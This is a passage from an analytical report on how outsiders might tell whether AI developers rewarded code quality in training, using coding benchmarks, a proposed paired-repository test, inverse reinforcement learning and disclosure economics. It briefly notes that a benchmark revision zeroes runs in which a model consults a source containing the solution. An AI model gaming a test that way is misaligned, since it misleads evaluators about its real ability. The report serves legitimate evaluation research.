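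Later results can't simply be added to the table. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports Extended scores of 62.8 for Fable 5 and 63.6 for Fable 5.1, both at medium effort. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on Main, with 54.6. These figures use version 1.1 of the benchmark, which gives zero to runs that consult a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Any difference from the June scores could therefore reflect the change in rules as well as changes in the models.

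According to Epoch AI, Cognition also runs models in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Each harness can add instructions about style, so part of the difference between two models could come from their harnesses. Cognition has since released version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately.

FrontierCode is also only partly held out. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but they come from well-known open-source projects whose code the models have probably read. The prompts include each project's guidelines on style, tests and automatic checks, so a model may score well by following stated rules, without having to infer unstated ones.

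Cognition's *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) says the model follows existing conventions well and prefers targeted bug fixes to large refactors, but gives no figures. Anthropic reported that at high effort the model tends to refactor code without being asked. Both could be true, because Cognition's remark concerns bug fixes and doesn't specify an effort setting. An outsider comparing patch sizes should therefore hold the type of task and the effort setting constant.

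### Decay over repeated edits

A poor design may cause no problems until someone has to build on it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having models make a sequence of changes to the same code. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the model starts with an old version of a project and works toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

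Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work. The "architect" examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and then the "programmer" implements them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so the model increasingly has to work with code it wrote itself.

After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the starting and target versions the model has closed. The result, a, is 0 if the number of passing tests hasn't changed and 1 if every target test passes. It is negative if the model has made things worse overall. They combine the rounds into an average called EvoScore:

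EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here i is the round number, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one model scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The steady model leads 0.60 to 0.57 when γ = 1, but the improving model leads 0.71 to 0.60 when γ = 2.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. Most broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Twelve of the 20 models broke such tests more often in later rounds.

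This may result from earlier bad design, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the later rounds are harder because models complete the easy requirements first. An outsider could separate the two causes by stopping the model halfway and giving the same remaining requirements to two copies of it. One copy would continue from its own code, and the other from human-written code that passes the same tests. If the first copy did worse, the model's own design would be the likely reason.

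Raising γ moved GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models down the rankings and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the developers trained their models differently. But EvoScore counts only passing tests, so a model could rise because it keeps making progress on hard requirements, even if nobody rewarded it for maintainable code.

### Was surface style rewarded, or just easy to learn?

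SWE-CI also compares the style of model and human code on tasks that the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, which reflects conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored lower on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models write code that looks tidy but is more complex than human code.

Part of the contrast may come from the experiment itself, because the programmer agent had instructions to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. The models changed fewer lines than the human developers, who were free to reorganise the code. The index falls as a file gets longer, so a developer can raise it by splitting a large file in two, while a model that adds code to the existing file will lower it.

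If the contrast is real, it has two possible explanations. Developers may have rewarded surface style, perhaps with a checker like Pylint. Kadam's experiments produced a similar pattern, with many fewer findings but no clear change in complexity. Alternatively, surface style may be easier to learn. The nearby code contains most of the information needed to choose a good name or keep a line short, whereas a simple structure requires planning across a whole file or project.

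Three comparisons can help decide between them:

1. **Across developers.** A reward used by one company should set its models apart. When three-quarters of the models from eight developers beat human code on Pylint, a shared cause is more likely. Ease of learning is one candidate, and similar training data is another.
2. **Across settings.** A strong Pylint reward should produce tidy code even when there is no tidy code nearby to copy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B had about 46 Pylint findings per 100 source lines on easy contest problems. That counts against a strong, general Pylint reward for that model.
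3. **Across rules.** If models learn style by imitation, they should do best on the rules that human programmers usually follow. A Pylint reward should also improve rules that programmers often ignore. Chen and colleagues report only overall scores, but an outsider could run the comparison on new solutions to their public tasks.

The first two comparisons favour ease of learning as the explanation for the general pattern. They don't rule out a reward at any one company, because a modest reward could strengthen a habit the model already had.

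A good Pylint score can also hide a model's failure to adapt to a project's conventions. If a project allows longer lines than Pylint's settings do, a model can score higher than the project's own developers by ignoring their convention. To tell whether a model adapts to each project or just writes generally tidy code, an outsider needs to test it on projects with opposing conventions.

### The paired-repository test

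The test uses two versions of each repository that behave identically but follow opposite conventions. A model rewarded for fitting the project should change its style between them, while one rewarded for a single general style should write much the same code in both.

The procedure is:

1. Collect 24 small Python projects that the models haven't seen, each with thorough tests.
2. Choose five conventions that a script can count: whether functions have docstrings (short descriptions at the top), whether parameters have type annotations, whether fixed numbers have names, whether functions return early, and whether text uses single or double quotation marks.
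3. For each project, toss a coin to decide which side of each convention the first version follows. Give the second version the opposite side every time, so that neither version is consistently the tidier one.
4. Run the existing tests on both versions to confirm that they behave identically.
5. Write five tasks per project that require new functions. In each task, make sure that an existing function could do part of the work, so that the same runs also measure reuse.
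6. Have the model attempt each task four times in each version, with the same harness, the same effort setting and no instructions about style. This makes 24 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 960 attempts per model.
7. Repeat the test with the conventions written in an AGENTS.md file.

The main outcome is the switch score, calculated separately for each convention. For docstrings, it is the share of new functions with a docstring in the version that uses them, minus the share in the version that doesn't. A score of 1 means the model adapts completely, and 0 means it doesn't adapt. The calculation uses only working patches from tasks that the model solved in both versions.

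Quotation marks serve as a control. A reward for readable code has little reason to favour either kind, so this score shows how readily the model copies its surroundings. The table gives invented results:

| Docstrings where the project uses them | Docstrings where it doesn't | Docstring switch score | Quotation-mark switch score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | Adapts to the project |
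| 98% | 88% | 0.10 | 0.90 | Copies neutral habits but prefers docstrings everywhere |
| 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 | Adapts poorly in general |

A reward for fitting the project should produce the first result, but the result is weak evidence of such a reward. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the style of what came before, so the model may adapt to the project without being rewarded for it.

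The second result is more informative. The model can evidently copy local habits but still adds docstrings where the project has none, so something in its training must favour them. That could be a general style reward or fine-tuning examples full of docstrings, so the result supports claim 1, that quality affected training, more strongly than claim 2, that quality was an explicit reward. The third result reveals little about rewards because the model does not adapt even to the neutral convention.

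The AGENTS.md condition shows whether a model can adapt when told to. If its docstring switch score rises from 0.10 to 0.85, the model follows explicit instructions over its general preference. This would fit a general style preference combined with a reward for following instructions. If the score stays at 0.10, the preference is strong enough to override the project's stated rules.

The sample size depends on how much switch scores vary between projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ between two releases, at the usual 95% confidence level, the approximate number of pairs is:

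n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² + 2

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change across pairs, and the final 2 is a correction for small samples. If σ is 0.25 and the outsider wants to detect a change of 0.15, the formula gives 24 pairs. If a single release's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval around their average is about ±0.11. This σ is a guess, so the outsider should first run a pilot on a few pairs and recalculate. Extra attempts at the same tasks can't replace extra pairs, because they don't show how the model behaves in other projects.

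Before using the test on a frontier model, the outsider should try it on models whose training is better known. Cosine's Lumen Outpost and its base model, Kimi K2.6, are a natural choice because Lumen Outpost was reportedly penalized in training for departing from local conventions. If Lumen Outpost adapts no better than Kimi K2.6, either the penalty had little effect or the test isn't sensitive enough to detect it. In that case, a similar result from a frontier model would be weak evidence that its developer hadn't used such a reward.

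## Telling a reward apart from other causes

Careful measurement can show that a model's style has changed between releases, or that it writes docstrings even in projects that have none, but not why. A formula links a change in a model's behaviour to the reward behind it. Outsiders can rarely fill in its values, but it shows which facts they lack and which other causes would produce the same behaviour.

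### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning usually pulls a language model in two directions. The model should earn as much reward as possible, but it should also stay close to the reference model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's outputs. It equals zero only if the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

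Write R(x, y) for the reward that output y earns on prompt x, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces that output. Both parts of the objective are averages over the model's outputs, so for each prompt they combine into one:

average of [R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Now multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(R/β), and divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

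π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on what the model learns, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when an outsider compares two outputs.

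Suppose the reference model put comments in 30% of its programs, the trained model puts them in 60%, and the reward depended on nothing else. The implied gap between a program with comments and one without is:

β × [ln(0.60/0.30) − ln(0.40/0.70)] = β × ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25β

The 3.5 is the factor by which the odds of a comment rose, from 0.43 to 1.5.

The formula gives the reward for comments as 1.25β, but frontier developers keep β secret. If passing every test earns 1, comments earned anywhere from 0.0125 when β is 0.01, which is only enough to break ties, to 1.25 when β is 1, which is more than correctness earned. A developer can also drop the penalty altogether, in which case the formula doesn't apply and the size of the change depends largely on how long training ran.

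The reference model is usually unavailable too, because companies release the finished model and not the checkpoint before it. Substituting the previous release is risky. If that release put comments in 45% of its programs, the calculation gives a gap of 0.61β, about half the true figure. If it put them in 75%, the result is −0.69β, which makes a reward for comments look like a penalty.

Even with β and the reference model in hand, an outsider couldn't be sure that there was a reward. Fine-tuning on examples of which 60% contain comments can also move a model from 30% to 60%. The two causes may differ on individual kinds of prompt, because a fixed reward multiplies the odds everywhere by 3.5, while imitation pulls every rate towards that of the examples:

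| Reference model's comment rate | After a fixed reward for comments | After imitating examples with comments in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 93% | 60% |

But a developer can choose examples that remove this difference. It could sample programs from the reference model, keep all the ones with comments, discard five in seven of the rest, and fine-tune on what remains. A model that imitated this set perfectly would match the reward column exactly.

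Preference training creates a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula to train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In theory, the result is the same as if the developer had first fitted a reward to those pairs and then optimised it. A model trained this way on pairs that favour readable code could therefore behave as if claim 2, an explicit reward in reinforcement learning, were true when only claim 1 is.

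### What inverse reinforcement learning has recovered

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from behaviour. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach robots from demonstrations, and a few have now tried it on language models.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a known toxicity score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs by searching for a scoring rule that rated non-toxic outputs from the trained model well above toxic outputs from the original one. On 500 test sentences, the recovered rules classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

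This is weaker evidence than it sounds for someone who doesn't know what the developer rewarded. Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the reward concerned toxicity and built their pairs around it. If an outsider paired commented programs from a new model with uncommented ones from an old model, the same method would find a "reward" for comments whether or not the developer had rewarded them.

Two of their other results matter for code quality. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than chance. A failed attempt to recover a reward therefore doesn't show there was none. The method also produced a different rule after each of its 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rules performed about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text.

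In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) learn the property from the models' responses instead of choosing it in advance. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, then train a scorer to pick out the trained model's response. The unknown Z(x) cancels because all five responses answer the same prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards, and matched them on 84% to 88% of pairwise choices. They then used the recovered rewards to train new models from the same baseline. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new models' answers over the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

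These experiments concerned chat, and the researchers had access that a frontier company's customers lack, since customers can sample only the finished model. Joselowitz and colleagues needed outputs from the model before and after training, as well as the base model's internal activations. Beigi and colleagues needed only outputs, but they needed many from both models. Raising the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. The method would be easier to try on Cosine's Lumen Outpost, with Kimi K2.6 as the baseline.

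Even then, the method returns a score for any two models whose outputs differ, including two that differ only in their fine-tuning examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows formally that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning on examples is equivalent to a form of IRL, and a researcher can recover a reward from the resulting model. A recovered reward therefore describes how two models differ, but does not show that anyone used it in training.

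A reward recovered in readable form would at least be easier to compare with Pylint's rules or a published rubric. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) recovered rewards as Python programs, but from demonstrations in mazes, simulated robots and Android apps, not from a language model's own training.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

More data would not solve all of these problems. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that different rewards can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. In statistical terms, such a reward is partially identifiable, because the data can narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

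Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same optimal model if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. An outsider therefore can't tell a bonus of 1 for readable code from a penalty of 1 for unreadable code.

Skalse and colleagues found further ambiguities for agents that act in several steps and favour better actions without always choosing the best. One involves when rewards arrive. Suppose a coding agent gains 0.1 for every bad variable name it fixes and loses 0.1 for every one it introduces, but its total from these edits is reset to zero when it submits. If later rewards aren't discounted, the agent should behave exactly as if names had never counted. Another ambiguity involves random rewards. A grader that gives a certain kind of code 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same effect as one that always gives it 0.5.

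An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less, since its behaviour shows which option scored highest but not by how much. Real models come close to this when they show a habit almost every time. If the comment rate rises from 30% to 99%, the implied reward gap is 5.4β, and if it rises to 99.9%, the gap is 7.8β. An outsider would need thousands of programs to tell 99% from 99.9%.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They warn that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest observing behaviour in several. This is a theoretical argument for designs like the paired-repository test.

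All of these results assume that the observer knows how reward turns into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. The paper is mainly about human behaviour, which no simple rule describes, but the same problem arises with language models. The formula above describes a model that has finished optimising a single reward, whereas companies stop training before that point and train in several stages. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the shift in behaviour would reflect the rescaled reward rather than the one the developer wrote.

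According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always find degenerate solutions when it tries to infer both the reward and the training method from one stream of behaviour. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs knowledge from another source or experiments that change one possible cause at a time.

### Harness instructions

A harness can add its own instructions about style. If a company revises them when it releases a new model, users see the two changes as one.

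The test is to run both releases through the bare API, which sends the model only the task, and then to run each release in both harnesses. With these invented figures for the share of programs containing comments, the harness is mostly responsible:

| | Old harness | New harness | Bare API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older release | 30% | 55% | 28% |
| Newer release | 35% | 60% | 32% |

When a user upgrades the model and the harness together, the rate doubles from 30% to 60%. But the older release reaches 55% with the new harness alone, and the two releases differ by only 4 points on the bare API.

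Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, give a reason to take instructions seriously as a cause of tidy code. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would tell someone about, for example, a disappointing cake, and inferred how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. Instructions to favour one goal shifted these weights in the expected direction for all three companies' models, and more sharply than they shifted people's. The experiment concerned polite speech, but a request for tidy code could plausibly have as strong an effect.

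A small difference on the bare API doesn't rule out a reward. If a model was trained inside its harness, as codex-1 reportedly was, its habits may appear only there, so comparing the two releases in the same harness is more informative. The API may also not be completely bare, since a company can add instructions that customers never see.

### Reasoning effort

A model that thinks for longer may find a simpler structure, or it may add features and checks nobody asked for. Either would change the measured style of its code even if the reward stayed the same, which is why Sonar's GPT-5 series was hard to interpret.

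An effort setting such as "medium" may produce more thinking in one release than in another, so comparing releases at the same setting isn't enough. The outsider should run each release at every setting, record how many reasoning tokens it uses, and plot the style measure against that number. If the two releases follow the same curve, effort explains the difference in style between them. If their style differs at equal numbers of tokens, something else must contribute.

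Murthy and colleagues found that models with a small reasoning budget put more weight on being informative than on being kind. To compare no reasoning with some, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both conditions, but switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash and from GPT-4o to o4-mini. The Google and OpenAI comparisons therefore changed the model as well as the reasoning budget, which is a confound to avoid.

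A reward could depend on effort, for instance if the developer graded quality only in long agentic tasks. A gap between releases that appears only at high effort would fit this explanation, so the outsider should report the gap at each effort level, not just the average.

### Training data and distillation

A frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra may have picked up its style from examples that earlier models wrote. Outsiders can't inspect those examples, but they can study related open models to learn which traits carry over when one model is trained on another's output.

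Among the models Huang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B may be such a pair. The comparison below is evidence about distillation only if Nvidia trained its model on DeepSeek's outputs, which an outsider should confirm in Nvidia's documentation before relying on the comparison. Qwen3-235B and LG AI Research's EXAONE-4.0-32B serve as reference points. All figures are per 100 source lines, for correct solutions to easy problems.

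| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | EXAONE-4.0-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment lines | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 10.05 |
| Pylint warnings | 0.54 | 83.46 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| All other Pylint findings | 49.34 | 47.78 | 49.38 | 44.91 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 47.73 | 47.49 | 46.33 | 40.85 |

The DeepSeek and Nvidia models closely match on comments, complexity and most Pylint findings. Their lack of comments is distinctive, since several other leading models in the study wrote more than 20 comment lines per 100 source lines. If the Nvidia model learned from DeepSeek's outputs, it could have picked up this habit without any reward for or against comments.

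The warnings show the opposite pattern, with a density about 155 times as high in the Nvidia model. Huang and colleagues don't identify the rule responsible. The density is close to one warning per line and rises to 94.52 on hard problems, which suggests a single rule that applies to almost every line. Unusual indentation is a plausible candidate, because Pylint can report it on each indented line. The figure would then reflect one formatting quirk counted many times, perhaps even one introduced when someone saved the programs. Running Pylint again on the public solutions would identify the rule.

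A student can therefore match its teacher on most measures and differ greatly on one. An outsider would wrongly rule out a link if they looked only at warnings, and might be too confident of one if they looked only at comments. EXAONE matches DeepSeek even more closely than the Nvidia model does, so without evidence of lineage, a similar style can't establish that one model learned from another. All three may have learned from similar data, or their developers may have used similar rewards.

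For a closed model, arbitrary habits are better evidence of distillation than good ones. Two developers might both reward descriptive names, but neither has much reason to reward a particular placeholder name or a stock phrase in comments. If a new release shares many such quirks with an older model, it was probably trained on that model's outputs, and its tidiness may come from them too. If it is much tidier than its likely teacher, the teacher's typical outputs can't explain the whole change, though the developer might have fine-tuned it on only the teacher's tidiest outputs.

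The most direct experiment is to fine-tune an open model on programs from the suspected teacher, with no reward. If the student's comment rate, naming and complexity change as much as the new release's did, imitation is enough to explain the shift. Some companies' terms restrict training on their models' outputs, so the outsider may have to use an open teacher.

Murthy and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on open models, testing all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two preference-training methods. The starting model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the final balance between informativeness and kindness more than the feedback or the method did. If the same is true of coding style, a difference in style between two companies' models is poor evidence that they used different rewards, because their starting models also differed.

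### General capability

A reward for passing tests can change style if correct programs already tend to look different from incorrect ones. Suppose the earlier model, which put comments in 30% of its programs, passed its tests 70% of the time when it wrote comments and only 20% when it didn't, perhaps because writing them helped it plan. If it is then trained with a reward of 1 for passing, nothing for comments, and a β of 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by about 22,000 relative to the failing ones. Almost all its programs are now correct, and the share with comments rises from 30% to 60%.

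That is the same rise from 30% to 60% that a reward for comments produced earlier. The difference appears when the outsider looks only at passing programs:

| | Reference model | After a reward for tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with comments, among all programs | 30% | 60% |
| Programs with comments, among passing programs | 60% | 60% |

The comment rate among passing programs has not changed. A reward for comments would have raised that rate too, which is another reason to compare releases only on tasks that both solved. A more capable model can still write more comments on those tasks, because it may have learned to comment on hard problems and then done the same on easy ones.

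A second check is to compare two models from different generations with equal pass rates, such as a small new model and a large old one. Kadam found a strong correlation between programming success and clean code, so models of similar ability should have similar style. If the small new model writes much tidier code than the large old one, capability is a less likely explanation. Size itself might also affect style, so several such pairs would be better than one.

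### Length penalties

Comments, blank lines and long names all use tokens, so pressure to write less or more can look like a change in the reward for quality.

The best way to detect length pressure is to look at choices that don't affect length, such as calling a variable `price` instead of `value`, which makes a program clearer. A length penalty is enough to explain a new release that changes only in ways that save tokens, but not one that also picks the clearer of two equally long options more often. The outsider can also check the model's ordinary prose, since a general length penalty should shorten explanations and emails along with code.

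Another approach is to compare programs of the same length. Beigi and colleagues did this with chat answers, checking whether people or judges still saw an improvement when neither answer benefited from being longer. For code, the outsider could match pairs of correct solutions to the same task by number of source lines, then ask blind reviewers which is more readable. This will miss any benefit that comes from brevity itself.

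The content of extra text can also help identify its cause. Beigi and colleagues found that a reward favouring long answers responded to elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In code, the equivalent would be comments such as `# compute the fee` above a line that obviously computes the fee. A rise in comments that repeat the code points to pressure for length, while a rise in comments that explain a decision fits a quality reward better.

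A quality reward can itself shorten code, as Robeyns and Aitchison's did, so evidence of length pressure does not count against every kind of quality reward.

### Habits under contrary instructions

The last test measures how firmly a habit is fixed. The outsider gives each release the same tasks with an added instruction not to write comments, and records how often it writes them anyway.

Raw percentages make the result easy to misread. Suppose the instruction lowers the comment rate from 30% to 7% in the older release and from 60% to 20% in the newer one. The instruction cuts the odds of a comment by a factor of about six in both, so the newer release's higher remaining rate reflects only its higher starting rate. If the rate in the newer release fell only to 45%, the odds would drop by a factor of less than two, and the habit would be more resistant than in the older release.

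A neutral habit, such as quotation-mark style, can serve as a control, as in the paired-repository test. If a model readily switches quotation marks when told to but keeps adding comments when told not to, a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the comments. Varying how firmly the instruction is worded would show how firm it must be before the model stops adding them.

The test measures a habit's strength better than its origin. Training on millions of commented examples could make a model keep commenting after being asked to stop, even without a reward for readable code. And a model rewarded for obedience as well as readable code would stop when asked.

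If the instruction banning comments also lowers the model's pass rate, the comments were probably helping it reason, as Composer 2's may have done, and a reward based on tests alone could have reinforced them. If the pass rate stays the same, that explanation becomes less likely and a preference for how the code looks becomes more likely.

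## Allowing for selective disclosure and commercial interests

Almost all the evidence so far comes from companies with commercial interests. Developers write their own system cards and launch posts, and Sonar and Cognition, two of the main sources of code-quality measurements, sell products to programmers. Discarding every statement from an interested party would leave an outsider with little evidence, so it is more useful to compare how likely each statement or silence would be if the developer had used a code-quality reward with how likely it would be if the developer hadn't.

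### When silence is bad news

Customers like readable code, so a developer that rewarded it in training has a reason to tell them. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that if a seller can prove the quality of its product at no cost, buyers should take silence to mean that the quality is as bad as possible.

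In a simple model, each developer has a score from 0 to 100 for how well its training rewards readable code, and every score is equally common. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by proving its score. Once those developers have published, customers know that the remaining developers score between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. Now every developer above 25 gains by publishing, and the process repeats until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish.

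Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to training rewards, OpenAI's decision to drop its phrase about human style after September 2025 would be strong evidence that the company had stopped rewarding style.

### Why the argument fails for training rewards

Unravelling depends on disclosure not harming the developer, but describing a reward helps rivals copy it. Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing loses a developer the equivalent of 10 points, so a developer with a score of *t* receives *t* − 10 if it publishes. If everyone below *t* is silent, customers credit each silent developer with *t*/2. The two amounts are equal at *t* = 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and customers assume they score 10.

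| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What customers assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a score of 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Scores below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Scores below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

If disclosure costs 50, no developer discloses, so a developer's silence is not evidence about its reward. The cost may also be higher for a developer with a better reward, since rivals gain more from copying it. In that case, some of the silent developers could be among those with the best rewards.

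Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the developer has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose disclosure is free but only half of developers have any proof of their score. Customers can't tell a developer that has no proof from one that is hiding a bad result. Developers with proof then publish only scores above about 41, which is also the score customers expect from a silent developer and is not far below the overall average. If 90% of developers had proof, the figure would fall to 24.

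A frontier developer surely knows whether it wrote a quality reward, but it may not know whether the reward improved anything. To find out, it would have to train a second model without the reward, as Robeyns and Aitchison did with their small models. That would be very expensive at frontier scale. Outsiders also can't tell whether the people who write a launch post know the details of training.

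The most serious problem is that outsiders can't check a claim about training. Grossman, Milgrom, Verrecchia and Dye all assume that a seller can withhold the truth but can't lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies the opposite case, in which a speaker can lie without direct penalty and nobody can verify the claims. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

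In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, cheap talk can convey information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. If a developer wants customers to overestimate its score by 10 points, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, one for scores below 30 and one for scores above. A customer who hears the second message learns only that the score is above 30, which implies an average of 65. If the developer wants customers to overestimate by 25 points or more, no message is informative. Someone writing a launch post presumably wants readers to believe the score is as high as possible, whatever it actually is, which is an even greater conflict of interest.

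Claims about training have some credibility, because a false statement can bring legal trouble and former employees can contradict it. But these risks hardly apply to a phrase as vague as "cleaner code".

### What a promotional claim is worth

The worth of a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the claim is if the developer used a quality reward than if it didn't. Suppose that 90% of developers with a quality reward would advertise cleaner code, and so would 70% of those without one. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The ratio is:

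0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.29

An outsider who gave the reward a 50% chance before reading the advertisement should now give it 56%. Even if all developers with a reward advertised cleaner code, rather than 90%, the ratio would reach only 1.43, because so many developers without one would do the same.

The 70% may be telling the truth. Kadam found that models that solve more programming problems also tend to write cleaner code, so a developer that rewarded only passing tests could honestly advertise an improvement in code quality.

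Other statements can be worth much more. The figures in this table are also illustrative:

| Statement | Made by developers with a reward | Made by developers without one | Ratio if made | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our model writes cleaner code | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| We scored readability with a rubric grader during reinforcement learning | 15% | 1% | 15 | 0.86 |
| Our readability reward made the model write too many comments | 3% | 0.1% | 30 | 0.97 |

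A developer that didn't use a readability reward would rarely claim to have used a particular kind of grader. It would gain little more from this than from a vaguer claim, and its own researchers would know it was lying. A specific claim also gives outsiders something to test, as Cosine's description of its penalties does.

Describing a reward may help a company's rivals, which makes a company's statement that it uses one more credible. For the same reason, most companies with a reward would say nothing about its form, so the absence of such a statement hardly changes the odds. But on these figures, a launch post that didn't mention clean code at all would count noticeably against a reward, since nearly every developer with one would have boasted about the result.

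Admitting a fault can put customers off, so Cursor's admission that Composer 2 had begun to leave long chains of thought in code comments is more believable than a boast. But it is direct evidence only of that behavior, and doesn't show that Cursor rewarded readable comments. At most, it makes the rest of Cursor's report a little more credible, including the statement that Cursor used rewards for coding style.

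Companies can also use small admissions to win trust. When a company reports a fault along with its solution, it is partly advertising the solution. OpenAI's account of how its coding models came to damage users' edits less often is an example, but the detail about the simulated user still makes it good evidence of the reward it describes.

### How much developers disclose about post-training

The value of silence as evidence also depends on how common it is. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models as of May 2025, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 40.69. Exame's news report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still treated this edition as the most recent.

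The most relevant question is which capabilities a company optimised for during post-training. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed this. Wan and colleagues don't name the seven in the text, but their subtotals show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were not among them. Each of these four earned only one of the four points for capabilities, and it must have been for publishing results of capability tests, because every company except Midjourney earned that point.

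The scoring sheet for OpenAI's o3 confirms this and gives the reason. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI's answer quotes its launch post, which calls o3 its most powerful reasoning model and lists coding among its strengths. The scorers gave no point because OpenAI had described what the model does well without disclosing what it specifically optimised for.

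OpenAI also scored zero for describing the stages of training and the objective of each. Anthropic did too, according to another set of subtotals. It earned at most three of the 34 points for how companies build their models, and three were for how it acquires data, which leaves none for stages or objectives.

A company could get full marks on these questions without disclosing whether it rewarded code quality. The index team's example of a good answer about post-training lists "coding ability" as one item, alongside tool use and skill in languages other than English. An answer with that level of detail needn't include whether the company rewarded anything beyond passing tests.

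The average Foundation Model Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new questions and left only nine unchanged, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed. Participation is a better measure of the decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. OpenAI submitted a report in 2025, but Anthropic did not, so the index team compiled Anthropic's answers from public sources.

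One of the companies that declined told the team it was too busy. Dye's argument depends on innocent silences like this one, because an outsider who sees only an empty entry can't tell them from concealment.

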